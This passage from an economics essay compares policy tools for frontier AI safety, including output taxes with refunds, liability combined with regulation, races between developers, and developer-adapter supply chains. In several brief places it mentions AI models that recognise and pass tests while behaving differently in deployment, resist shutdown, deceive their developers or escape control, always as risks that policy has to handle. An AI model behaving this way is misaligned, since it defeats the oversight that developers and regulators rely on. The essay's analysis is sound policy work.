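The subsidy alone cuts illegal dumping by 42 percent, but it also makes waste cheaper to produce, so total waste rises by 45 percent. Adding the output tax removes this side effect, so the government can afford a subsidy large enough to end the dumping. The tax also raises more than three times the cost of the larger subsidy. These figures come from a model with assumed demand curves and leave out the losses that taxes cause elsewhere in the economy.

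A safety subsidy probably has little effect on frontier AI output at present. Fullerton and Mohr show that subsidizing pollution control raises total pollution only if output grows by a larger percentage than pollution per unit falls, and they expect output to change little where pollution control is a small part of a firm's costs. Gan assumes a starting point where safety research takes only 5 percent of compute, so an output tax would matter mainly if that share grew.

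Applied to AI, the package might tax revenue from frontier models and refund part of the tax for safety work that an auditor can check. This would only partly replace the missing tax on carelessness, because the derivation requires a subsidy for every clean input, and Fullerton and Wolverton acknowledge that officials may find it hard to identify them all. For example, a specialist's persistence in looking for a dangerous ability is a clean input, but it produces no invoice. A refund that covered only visible effort would pull staff away from such work when the two compete for their time.

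The other caveats also apply to AI. Where an industry produces several pollutants, the output tax has to match the worst of them, with partial refunds for the less harmful ones. A government taxing AI would therefore need to rank risks as different as fraud and biological weapons. In an open economy, the tax would have to cover imports, which for AI means models that foreign companies sell over the internet. A generous refund can also lead people to create waste to collect it, and an AI developer might similarly relabel ordinary research as safety research.

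The refund should be smaller because raising public funds costs more than the amount raised. Fullerton and Wolverton (2003), in *The Two-Part Instrument in a Second-Best World*, find in their simplest case that the subsidy, as a share of the price the buyer pays, should equal the harm divided by the full cost of raising one unit of revenue. At the toy model's figure of 1.3 for that cost, the subsidy rate falls by about 23 percent. The accompanying tax should include an extra component to fund other government spending.

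### Rules before harm and liability after it

Many dangerous activities are subject to safety rules in advance and lawsuits afterwards. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) works out when it makes sense to use both. In the model, a party spends x on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, p(x). An accident does harm H, which differs between parties. Each party knows its own H, but the regulator knows only the distribution of H across parties.

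If courts made every party pay in full, each would choose the right amount of care. Victims sue only with some probability L, however, and a court cannot collect more than the party's wealth, W. The party therefore minimizes

x + p(x) × L × min(H, W),

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the harm and the wealth. It takes too little care whenever L is below 1 or W is below H. Regulation does not have this weakness, but the regulator has to set one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a party of average risk. It demands too much of the safe ones and too little of the dangerous ones.

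When parties face both a safety standard and liability, the standard raises the care of those who would fall below it under liability alone, and liability leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. The standard can therefore be lower than it would be without liability. In Shavell's example, the harm from an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care.

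| Wealth and chance of a lawsuit | Better single instrument | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the top row, the standard affects only the few parties who would do less than about $13,000 of harm. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that nobody takes more care than the standard requires, so adding liability to regulation changes nothing. The toy model gave the same pattern when liability raised the developer's share to less than 0.42.

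In Shavell's model, the regulator sees all the care a company takes but does not know the risk, while in the toy model it knows the risk but sees only part of the care. Adding liability helps in both models because it uses what the company knows and the regulator does not. An AI regulator probably lacks both kinds of knowledge. But a government may know more than a developer about some things, such as how close a hostile group is to making a biological weapon. In an extension of Shavell's model, only the regulator knows one component of the harm. The standard then also corrects companies that underestimate the danger. In his example, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 when that component is higher than the companies expect. When the component is much lower than they expect, they already take more than enough care, so the best standard is zero.

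Companies may also not know what a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if the court finds that its care fell below the legal standard. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, show that uncertainty about the standard distorts care even if victims always sue and companies can always pay. Suppose a company is already taking the socially best amount of care. One more unit costs it c and reduces the expected harm by the same amount. The company bears that harm only with probability R, the chance that a court finds its care inadequate, so it saves only c × R. The extra care also lowers R by an amount f, which saves it f times the expected harm, D. The net cost to the company of this last unit is

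c × (1 − R) − D × f.

The company takes too little care if this is positive and too much if it is negative. When nobody can predict the legal standard, a little extra care hardly changes the odds in court, so f is small and companies tend to take too little care. Kolstad and his co-authors gave genetic engineering as an example of a technology with an uncertain standard, and frontier AI seems similar today. A regulatory floor can correct the shortfall, though it cannot stop a company from being too cautious. Like Shavell, they conclude that the floor should be lower than the right level without liability. In a comment on the published version, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) treat its central claims as conjectures and complete the argument by adding a mild assumption.

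Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that these justifications depend on persistent errors in enforcement, and shows that differences in wealth are enough to justify combining the two. To illustrate with the toy model, suppose liability raises a rich developer's share to 0.6, while a poor developer has so little to lose that its share stays at 0.2. Liability alone gives a total net benefit of 0.80 from the two developers, and the best mandate alone gives 1.00. Liability with a floor of 0.857 gives 1.06, because the floor makes the poor developer take care and liability still induces some hidden effort from the rich one.

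A company might respond to liability by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Pommey studies firms in which a principal employs an agent who may be too poor to pay a penalty, and finds that the regulator should penalize only the principal. By the same logic, liability would be effective only if courts could make the parent company pay.

### When a package adds nothing or does harm

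Two instruments that act on the same decision can duplicate each other. In the toy model without exit, the best mandate requires v = 1. If the government adds a subsidy of 0.2 per unit, the developer still supplies exactly 1 because the subsidy is too small to induce more. The government spends 0.2 and gains nothing, and the cost of raising that money lowers the net benefit from 0.50 to 0.44. The same could happen with a safety compute floor. If the law required a developer to devote a fifth of its compute to safety research and counted free government compute towards that fifth, the developer could move its own chips back to making models more capable.

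One instrument can also weaken the other. Suppose a law exempts from liability any developer that meets the 0.667 floor. The developer's share of the avoided harm drops from 0.6 back to 0.2, and hidden effort drops to zero. The package is then worth 0.444, less than the 0.56 from liability without a floor. Shavell observes that the law generally holds companies liable for harm even when they comply with regulations, which fits his model.

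Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that complying with regulation should sometimes reduce or remove a firm's liability, because the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful activity when society gains more from innovation than the innovating firm does. They propose that regulators gather information about how risky firms are and set standards accordingly. Their argument is more convincing the better the standard captures the care that matters. In frontier AI, much of that care is hidden, so a partial reduction in liability is easier to defend than full protection, which would give up most of what liability contributes.

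Liability could also weaken a testing mandate by discouraging thorough testing. A developer that searches hard for flaws creates records that a plaintiff can later use to prove the developer knew about them. If courts punish known flaws much more severely than undiscovered ones, the developer has a reason to run the required tests without looking hard for problems. A rule that gives some credit for finding and reporting problems would reduce this danger.

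Subsidies can also make enforcement harder. Fullerton and Mohr show that giving companies technical help can fail to make up for a shortage of inspectors where the legal standard applies to each unit of output. The help lowers costs, so output grows, and the regulator may need more audits than before to meet the same target for total pollution.

The value of a package that rewards results depends on how well those results are measured. The package that pays for avoided harm beyond what the floor secures is worth 0.555. Suppose the regulator can verify the floor, but the developer can fake r units of the measured result at a cost to itself of r²/2. A payment of 0.4 per unit then leads it to fake 0.4 units. This wastes 0.08 of resources and adds 0.16 to public spending, which causes a further loss of 0.048. The package is then worth 0.427, less than the mandate alone.

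Each additional instrument also takes up officials' and the developer's time. The model leaves this out, and it would not take much extra time to cancel a gain as small as the 0.027 from adding a floor to liability. Shavell notes that liability has an advantage here because its costs arise only when harm has occurred, while a regulator has to check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong.

### Harm too large to pay for

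Packages that include an incentive on results depend on someone eventually observing the harm and making the developer pay. Both conditions may fail for the worst AI harms. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and victims have an even chance of winning a case against it. Its expected bill for a $1 trillion disaster is $50 billion, or 5 percent of the harm, and its expected bill for a $10 trillion disaster is the same. The developer still has a reason to make disasters less likely, but no financial reason to make a trillion-dollar disaster smaller unless it can bring the cost below $100 billion. If a catastrophe destroyed the courts or killed the people who would sue, the expected bill would be zero.

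By Shavell's reasoning, policymakers should rely mainly on regulation in such cases. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount that a court could collect, but no insurer could cover the largest losses either. In the toy model, the plain mandate also does better when liability is this weak, but it leaves hidden effort at zero. If preventing a catastrophe depends mainly on hidden effort, regulation alone may achieve very little.

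Incentives tied to results can still apply to some smaller harms. A developer that faces lawsuits over ordinary cyberattacks has a reason to secure its models, and the same safeguards may stop a much larger attack. This works only where the smaller and larger harms have overlapping causes. Liability for defamatory chatbot answers gives a company little reason to check whether a model would resist being shut down, and may even draw staff away from such checks.

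A government can also pay or penalize a developer for results that come before any harm, such as how long a model's safeguards hold out against an independent team. But such a payment rewards the developer for passing the test, and a model may recognize when someone is testing it. Paying for good results would be safest where the test closely resembles the real danger, as an attempt to steal a model's weights does. It would be much riskier for loss of control, because a model that behaves well only under test would earn its developer the full payment.

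## Models of developers racing each other

The toy model has only one developer, so no rival can overtake it while it works on safety. Economists who add rivals usually model a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being the first to build a very advanced AI, which brings most of the gain. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt every firm. *Information Hazards in AI Races* calls the choice between them the safety-performance trade-off.

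The risk of a shared catastrophe may do little to restrain developers. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms every player equally no matter who causes it, so the harm cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy, and a larger catastrophe deters no better than a smaller one. A fine would not cancel out if only the developer at fault had to pay it.

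In a race, a subsidy also changes how hard the rivals run.

### Cheaper compute for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a safety level of 4 means a 4 in 5 chance of avoiding one. The winner collects a prize if no disaster happens, and every developer suffers a loss if one does. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

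If compute becomes cheaper and a developer buys c times as much for each use, its safety is multiplied by c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, doubling both amounts multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by 0.84 if θ = 1.5 and by 1.19 if θ = 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues find the same dividing line when identical developers race. More expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. They checked this by solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, but did not prove it.

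Giving every developer the same discount on compute that it may use as it likes therefore raises the risk whenever θ is greater than α/β. (A fixed gift of compute smaller than what a developer would buy anyway would not change its choices in this model, because each further unit would still cost the same.) Nobody knows θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be helpful and harmless improve with size at a similar rate to models trained only to be helpful, which is weak evidence that θ is low. But that finding provides little evidence about systems capable enough to escape their developers' control.

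### Cheaper compute for one developer

If the government can charge each developer a different price for compute, a very large subsidy to one of them can prevent a disaster almost entirely. As that developer's compute becomes almost free, its rivals can no longer compete, so it can spend on safety without fear of losing, and the probability of avoiding a disaster approaches 1.

A smaller subsidy can have the opposite effect. It gives the subsidised developer a lead that its rivals can still hope to close, and they may cut safety to do so. A government that ran out of money or political support halfway could therefore leave the public in more danger than if it had offered no subsidy.

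Jensen and colleagues note that the result for large subsidies depends on a prize of fixed size. If better performance also brings rewards beyond the prize, the leader has a reason to keep improving performance after its rivals give up. That seems likely for frontier AI, where a more capable model can earn more from customers even without a competitor. The policy would also deliberately create a monopoly in a technology that many governments consider strategic.

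With a moderate subsidy, such as half-price compute, whom the government should help depends on θ. In an example where one developer is twice as productive as the other, helping only the stronger developer is best when θ is moderately high, because a longer lead lets it relax. When θ is higher still, it is best to subsidize neither. When θ is low, helping the weaker developer can be better.

A government that favours the more careful developer can make the race less safe. If careful means expecting a disaster to be worse, Jensen and colleagues find many cases in which it is safer to help the less careful developer, because if it fell behind it would cut more safety to catch up than the careful one would. Favouring the more careful developer is more reliable if one developer thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. It is then better to help the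 rival that thinks safety is difficult.

In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain summary of this work, Jensen concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising and that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit are "probably much better".

### Payments tied to a safety certificate

A follow-up summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three such policies. The first subsidizes only safety research. The second subsidizes all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that the developer will reach a set level of safety. The third penalizes developers that fall short of that level. All three promote safety better than unconditional compute subsidies. The certification-based subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than the safety-research subsidy, both in cost and in the safety they achieve.

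The certificate depends on how safe the developer will be after receiving the money, so a government does not have to guess which developer is careful. Developers may even benefit from the penalty. Each might prefer that everyone take more care but fear being the only one to do so, and a penalty on all of them removes that fear. In the toy model, a demanding mandate always left the developer worse off and gave it a reason to leave. This objection to mandates is weaker when developers are racing, provided that the mandate also binds the rivals.

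The ranking assumes that the auditor who issues the certificate can work out from a spending plan how safe the resulting system will be. This is harder than telling safety compute from other compute, which officials must do to pay for safety research and which is already difficult. In the model, the auditor can calculate safety because it follows from compute by a known formula and there is no hidden effort. In practice, developers with identical plans may put in very different amounts of hidden effort.

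Part of the ranking holds even if some effort is hidden from the auditor. In the toy model, a single grant for reaching a threshold of visible effort is worth more than the best per-unit subsidy (0.42 against 0.35). But both policies reduce hidden effort to zero. If a unit of hidden effort avoids 2.5 times as much harm as a unit of visible effort, having no policy is worth more than either (0.44).

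Audits can also be wrong, and the reward or fine must then be larger, as it must when inspectors miss cases. If a careless developer has a 50% chance of passing, the reward or fine must be at least twice the cost of taking care.

Auditors and regulators also need incentives to do their jobs well. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) argues that auditing builds trust only if people trust the auditors, the auditors have strong reasons to report accurately, and failing an audit has real consequences. *Both eyes open* (2023) models two ways to pay the regulators who monitor AI companies. The government can pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or pay them in advance and take the money back if they miss one. Regulators earn few bounties when companies behave well, so they have little reason to stay good at detection. Taking money back avoids this problem, but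 *Both eyes open* acknowledges that it requires another institution to monitor the companies. That institution would have the same difficulty observing the companies' safety effort as the regulators do.

A penalty for failing also gives developers a reason to conceal bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a safe harbour that reduces or waives penalties for companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it, with exceptions for serious or bad-faith cases. This would reward some of the work that regulators cannot see companies doing to look for problems, but only when a company finds a violation.

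### How many developers, and how well funded

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model how the number of firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. If more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

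In their model, firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms than that, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda's explanation, reported by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It can also lower the chance that AGI turns out catastrophically if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but it raises that chance if there are more. A likely reason is that extra resources bring the end of the race closer. Firms that look forward to that end then have more to lose by ruining it, while for firms that dread it, staying in the race is worth less and there is less reason to be careful.

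Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and progress. The limit must come first, because support in a crowded market would raise the risk. Generous support could also attract new firms and undo the limit. Even in the favourable case, AGI arrives sooner, so governments and outside researchers have less time to prepare. Nobody has established whether the present handful of frontier developers is above or below the critical number, so a government cannot use the model to decide whether to offer support today.

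Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could develop the technology more safely and encourage private firms to be more cautious.

### Rewards, sanctions and the date of release

Evolutionary game theory assumes that firms copy whichever strategies earn the most, rather than calculating their best move. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), by Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, uses this approach to compare rewards for safe developers with sanctions on unsafe ones. Both can reduce risk under some conditions. According to Jensen and colleagues, the main difference is that only sanctions can overregulate and suppress useful innovation. Rewards can speed up development while keeping it safe.

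That is an argument for rewards when officials are unsure how dangerous the technology is, because a mistaken sanction may stop something harmless. The argument is weaker if the government has to raise the money through taxes. It also assumes that somebody can tell safe developers from unsafe ones, which is necessary for both rewards and sanctions.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper that has not been peer reviewed, studies when two firms release their models. Quality improves with development time at a diminishing rate, and better models do less harm. The first firm to release gets a larger market share, so each tries to release just before the other, and both release too early.

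Among other policies, Qi considers a tax equal to the harm a model does. In the numerical example, the tax delays release from 0.38 to 0.78 units of time, although the best date is 2.64. It closes 54 percent of the gap in social welfare. The tax makes firms account for the harm but does not remove the advantage of releasing first. Qi concludes that only combining the tax with a minimum quality standard achieves the best outcome.

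The paper's own results do not support the word "only". Another proposition shows that the standard achieves the best outcome by itself, because neither firm can release its model before it is good enough, so the tax adds nothing. The tax falls short on its own partly because Qi sets it equal to the harm. A much higher tax on any model below the required quality would work like a standard enforced by a fine. Combining the two would be better justified if the regulator did not know the right standard or could not measure quality exactly, but the paper's model leaves out both problems.

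Qi also finds that a compulsory waiting period makes things worse, because firms announce earlier to keep their place in the queue and eventually release a less developed model. This result requires development to stop during the wait. If firms can keep improving the model, Qi finds that the delay raises quality. Qi also assumes that more development always makes a model safer, whereas most race models assume that greater capability brings greater danger. Qi's results therefore apply better to rushed products than to loss of control.

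### When a rule covers only part of the race

Firms might slow down without a regulator if they fear a disaster enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate z, on a scale where a firm's top speed is 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. Pacing means advancing no faster than safety research.

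Let a firm's own progress raise its profits at rate u and its rival's progress lower them at rate w. If the danger is constant once the leader is ahead of safety research, there are two critical levels of danger:

(1 − z)(u − w) and (1 − z)u.

Below the lower level, firms race, because even if both paced, each would lose more from slower growth than it would gain from reduced danger. Above the upper level, racing by both firms is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two levels, joint racing and joint pacing are both stable. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone.

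This suggests that combining a subsidy with a rule could help. With u = 2, w = 1 and z = 0.5, the critical levels are 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a danger of 0.4 will race. If public money for safety research raised z to 0.75, the levels would fall to 0.25 and 0.5. The firms could then either sustain pacing or keep racing, and a rule or an agreement might determine which. Fudenberg and Koh do not model a regulator or what determines z, so this extends their argument beyond what they show.

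Pacing is harder to sustain if rivals cannot see what a firm has built internally, because the firm can then build up a lead before anyone responds. With the same values, z = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing at a danger of 0.8 under Fudenberg and Koh's formula only if internal models become public within 0.35 units of time. At a danger of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. A duty to disclose internal capabilities would shorten this delay, but a mandate that applied only at release would not.

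A rule can also cover safety and leave speed alone. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much safety one more month of delay must buy before a racing developer accepts it. The delay must lower the cumulative danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule that set one pace for all of them, the hurdle for accepting the delay would be only 0.25 percent.

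The formula does not include spending on safety, so Gan finds that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race. The table gives his results for the critical period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists.

| | Compute share for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
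| Three developers racing | 50% | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 53% |
| Four developers racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three racing, each required to spend 25% on safety | 75% | 54% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace | 35% (its two rivals) | 57% |
| Three racing for a smaller prize (π = 0.25) | 8% | 49% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 6% |

Requiring every developer to spend more on safety makes them all race faster, because delay adds less protection once safety research is going well. Racing faster cancels some of the added safety, but the requirement still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points.

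Gan's model probably exaggerates how much faster developers would go. In the model, developers gain nothing from serving customers during the race, so those that must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety put the other 75 percent into research, whereas real developers need revenue from customers. The figures for the plain race are also assumptions. The 75 percent risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose κ so that three developers would put half of their compute into research. At a starting risk of 25 percent, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is still almost seven times the level under a common rule.

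Gan and Bueno de Mesquita's team differ on whether one firm's restraint leads rivals to slow down. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large enough, and by speeding up if it is smaller. In his main case, the prize is exactly at the threshold between these responses, so rivals do not react to a small slowdown. They do slow down if one developer almost stops, but this reduces risk only 27 percent as much as holding every developer to that pace would.

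Shrinking the prize lowers risk more than the safety requirement does. With three developers, reducing π from 0.5 to 0.25 means cutting the prize by two thirds. A tax on the winner's gains could do this in principle. It would directly reduce the incentive to hurry, and it would raise public money rather than spend it. In practice, it would be hard to separate the profits of being first from those of having a better product, and taxing both would also discourage useful improvements.

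## Models of AI supply chains and of developers who know more than the regulator

In the race models, each developer makes a finished product. But much of AI reaches users through a supply chain, in which one firm builds a general model and others adapt it and sell it for particular jobs. Laufer, writing in Fast Company Middle East, gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. The product's safety depends on work by both the general model's developer and the firm that adapts it, and each can leave some of that work to the other. A regulator therefore has to decide which of them to subsidize or place under a mandate.

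### A weak standard on the adapter alone

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari model this decision in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (journal version 2026). The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the adapter or both. The developer then brings the model to a safety level x. Finally, the adapter either raises that to a final level y or drops out, in which case neither firm earns anything. Buyers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue.

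In the simplest version, the firms have equal costs, revenue equals y, and each firm gets half. Their profits are

developer: y/2 − x²

adapter: y/2 − (y − x)².

With no rule, the adapter adds 0.25 to safety whatever the developer has done, because any further safety would cost it more than it brings in. The developer also adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.1875.

If the regulator now requires the adapter's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the requirement. The developer can stop contributing because it knows that the adapter must then reach 0.4 by itself to sell anything, and that the adapter still earns a small profit by doing so. The developer's half of the revenue is 0.2, and it has no costs, so it earns more than the 0.1875 it earned before.

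The table applies the paper's formulas to several rules.

| Floor on developer | Floor on adapter | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

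In this example, a floor on the adapter alone backfires if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. If the floor is below 0.375, the developer earns more by carrying on as before. If it is above 0.5, final safety must rise, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the adapter participating, so the adapter makes no profit.

The effect resembles the crowding out of hidden effort in the toy model, except that here a rule on one company gives another company a reason to do less.

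Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the adapter lowers final safety however the firms split the revenue, unless one of them takes all of it. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets a larger share. A floor can still lower safety if the firms renegotiate the split after they learn of the rule. In one example with a floor of 0.49, the split that maximizes joint profit gives the developer 88 percent of the revenue, and final safety falls to 0.49.

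In the full model, the firms decide at the same time how much safety and how much performance to add. In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues show that some floor on the adapter backfires unless safety and performance interfere with each other so strongly that the firms would avoid investing in both. In their model, a rule on the developer alone never backfires, but rules on both the developer and the adapter can if the developer's rule is too weak.

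### Why both firms may want the rule

In the last row of the table, the final level of safety doubles and both firms' profits rise by a third. The firms could not reach this outcome just by promising to. Suppose they agree that the developer will bring the model's safety to 0.5 and the adapter will raise it to 1. Once the developer has done its part, the adapter earns more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125) than by going to 1 (0.25). The developer would then earn only 0.125, less than it would have without the agreement. Because it foresees this, it does not contribute 0.5.

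A floor on each firm makes the promise enforceable. With a floor on the adapter, the developer knows that its investment will not go to waste, and the floor on the developer keeps it from leaving most of the work to the adapter. Laufer and colleagues note that both firms would pay for such a rule, up to the profit it adds. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation, although they might also do so to burden their rivals.

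These gains arise because buyers in the model pay for every unit of safety. That assumption is reasonable for a clinical notes application that might invent a diagnosis, because the hospital suffers from the mistake, but poor for an AI model that might help a stranger build a weapon. If buyers paid nothing for protection against such harm, the firms would supply little of it, and a weak floor could hardly make things worse. But a strong floor would then cost both firms money, so they would have no reason to welcome it.

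The model also assumes that an adapter can only add to the safety it receives. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that further training for performance can undo a developer's safety work, especially when anyone can download and modify the model. In that case, a rule on the developer would not guarantee the safety of the final product.

### A model in which minimum standards do not backfire

Tsoy reaches a different result in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In his model, one developer serves several adapters that compete for customers. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety. Each adapter then bargains with it over a fee for access, adds safety training of its own, and decides how much to produce. Using the model makes production cheaper but causes accidents, such as bad advice to a customer, and the adapters bear the cost of those. An adapter's cost per unit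 of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the number of safety training examples the developer has used, counting the model's initial safety as one example, and k is the number the adapter adds. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general examples are less useful for the adapter's particular task than the adapter's own. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as training grows, b is the part of the cost that safety training can reduce, and a is the part it cannot.

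Each adapter has a target for total safety, k + n^ρ, and adds whatever the developer has left undone. The target is

T = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where λ is the price of one of the adapter's examples and A is the profit it loses when its unit cost rises by one. If the developer does more, the adapter does less, but the total never falls.

A minimum standard for the adapters therefore changes nothing if it is below T, because they already meet it. A standard above T raises total safety, and the developer does not cut its own investment in response. A minimum standard for the developer cannot reduce total safety either, though it may not increase it.

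A calculation with invented numbers shows how the instruments differ. Suppose there are 16 adapters, each with a target of 10, every example costs 1, ρ = 0.5 and β = 1. One more example from the developer then saves the adapters a total of 8/√n. If the developer can capture half of that saving through its fees, it stops adding examples when its gain from one more, 4/√n, equals the cost of 1, which gives n = 16. These examples are worth 4 to each adapter, and each adapter adds the remaining 6.

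| Policy | Developer's examples | Worth to each adapter | Adapter's own examples | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Developer must supply 64 | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Developer must supply 144 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Adapters must reach a total of 12 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Accidents cost adapters twice as much | 16 | 4 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| Subsidy for half of the adapters' costs | 4 | 2 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
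| Subsidy for half of the developer's costs | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Doubling the cost of accidents, for example through fines, has the same effect on total safety as paying half of the adapters' training bill. Fines lower the firms' profits, while the subsidy raises them and costs the government about 97. The subsidy also leads the developer to cut its examples from 16 to 4, because the work they save the adapters is worth less to the adapters when the government pays for half of it.

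In this model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability for accidents from the adapters to the developer does not change investment or profits; the developer just charges more for access. This result depends on adapters being able to pay for the harm they cause. If they are small firms with few assets, moving liability to a rich developer would increase the share of the harm that someone pays for. New liability for the developer adds to the incentive for safety, but it also reduces that incentive by making the whole business less profitable. The first effect is stronger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

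### Paying the developer for what the adapters gain

The subsidy in the last row of the table addresses a different problem. The developer bears the full cost of its safety training, but the adapters keep part of the benefit. Together they would pay the developer to do more, but each bargains separately and only after the investment is complete, so the developer cannot count on recovering the full value. In this case, the developer captures half of the benefit, so a subsidy for half of its costs leads it to supply 64 examples, the number at which the benefit to all the adapters equals the cost.

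The subsidy does not make the products safer, because each adapter cuts its own training by as much as the developer's contribution grows. But it avoids duplicated work, so the industry spends 16 less in total. The government pays out about 32, and if each unit of public money again causes a loss of 0.3, the net gain is about 6.5. Tsoy suggests the government could recover part of the money by taxing the firms, which benefit from the subsidy.

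The subsidy would raise total safety only if it were large enough for the developer to exceed the adapters' target without their help. In the example, this happens only when the government pays more than 60 percent of the developer's costs. A smaller subsidy just saves the adapters money, because they are still doing safety work of their own that they can cut back. Adapters probably do no such work on dangers they can do little about, such as a model that deceives its own developer, so for those dangers even a small subsidy to the developer would increase safety.

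### Why the two models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining among the firms.

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, each extra unit of safety costs the adapter more than the last, while buyers pay the same for every unit. The adapter therefore adds 0.25 whatever the developer contributes. If the developer contributes less, the final product is less safe by the same amount and the developer loses revenue. A floor removes this deterrent because the adapter must make up the shortfall. In Tsoy's model, each additional example costs the adapter the same but prevents fewer accidents than the last, so the adapter makes up the shortfall even without a floor. A weak floor therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave work to the adapter.

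The models also differ in how the developer is paid. Laufer and his co-authors let the firms bargain over the developer's share of revenue before either invests. Because that share is then fixed, the developer gains nothing by saving the adapter work. In Tsoy's model, the firms negotiate the fee after the developer has invested, and an adapter with less left to do will pay more. An adapter with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Tsoy finds that this competition generally leads adapters to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit.

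Tsoy's account of payment seems closer to how companies usually pay for frontier models, by subscription or by usage. His account of the adapter's work is more doubtful. An adapter can collect more examples of bad legal advice at a roughly constant cost per example, but it may find it increasingly hard to remove a dangerous ability that the developer left in the model. Backfiring is therefore worth guarding against, particularly where a standard requires no more safety than the market already delivers. Including the developer in the rule is a sensible precaution, since neither model contains an example in which a rule on the developer alone reduces final safety.

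Neither model includes hidden effort. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, with audits that measure safety correctly and fines large enough to ensure compliance. He also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only lesser errors that become steadily rarer with more training. In practice, a developer under pressure to supply 64 examples might choose the cheapest ones instead of those that cover the cases that matter. The adapters would then have to make up for the missing cases, if they noticed them.

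### When only the developer knows the risk

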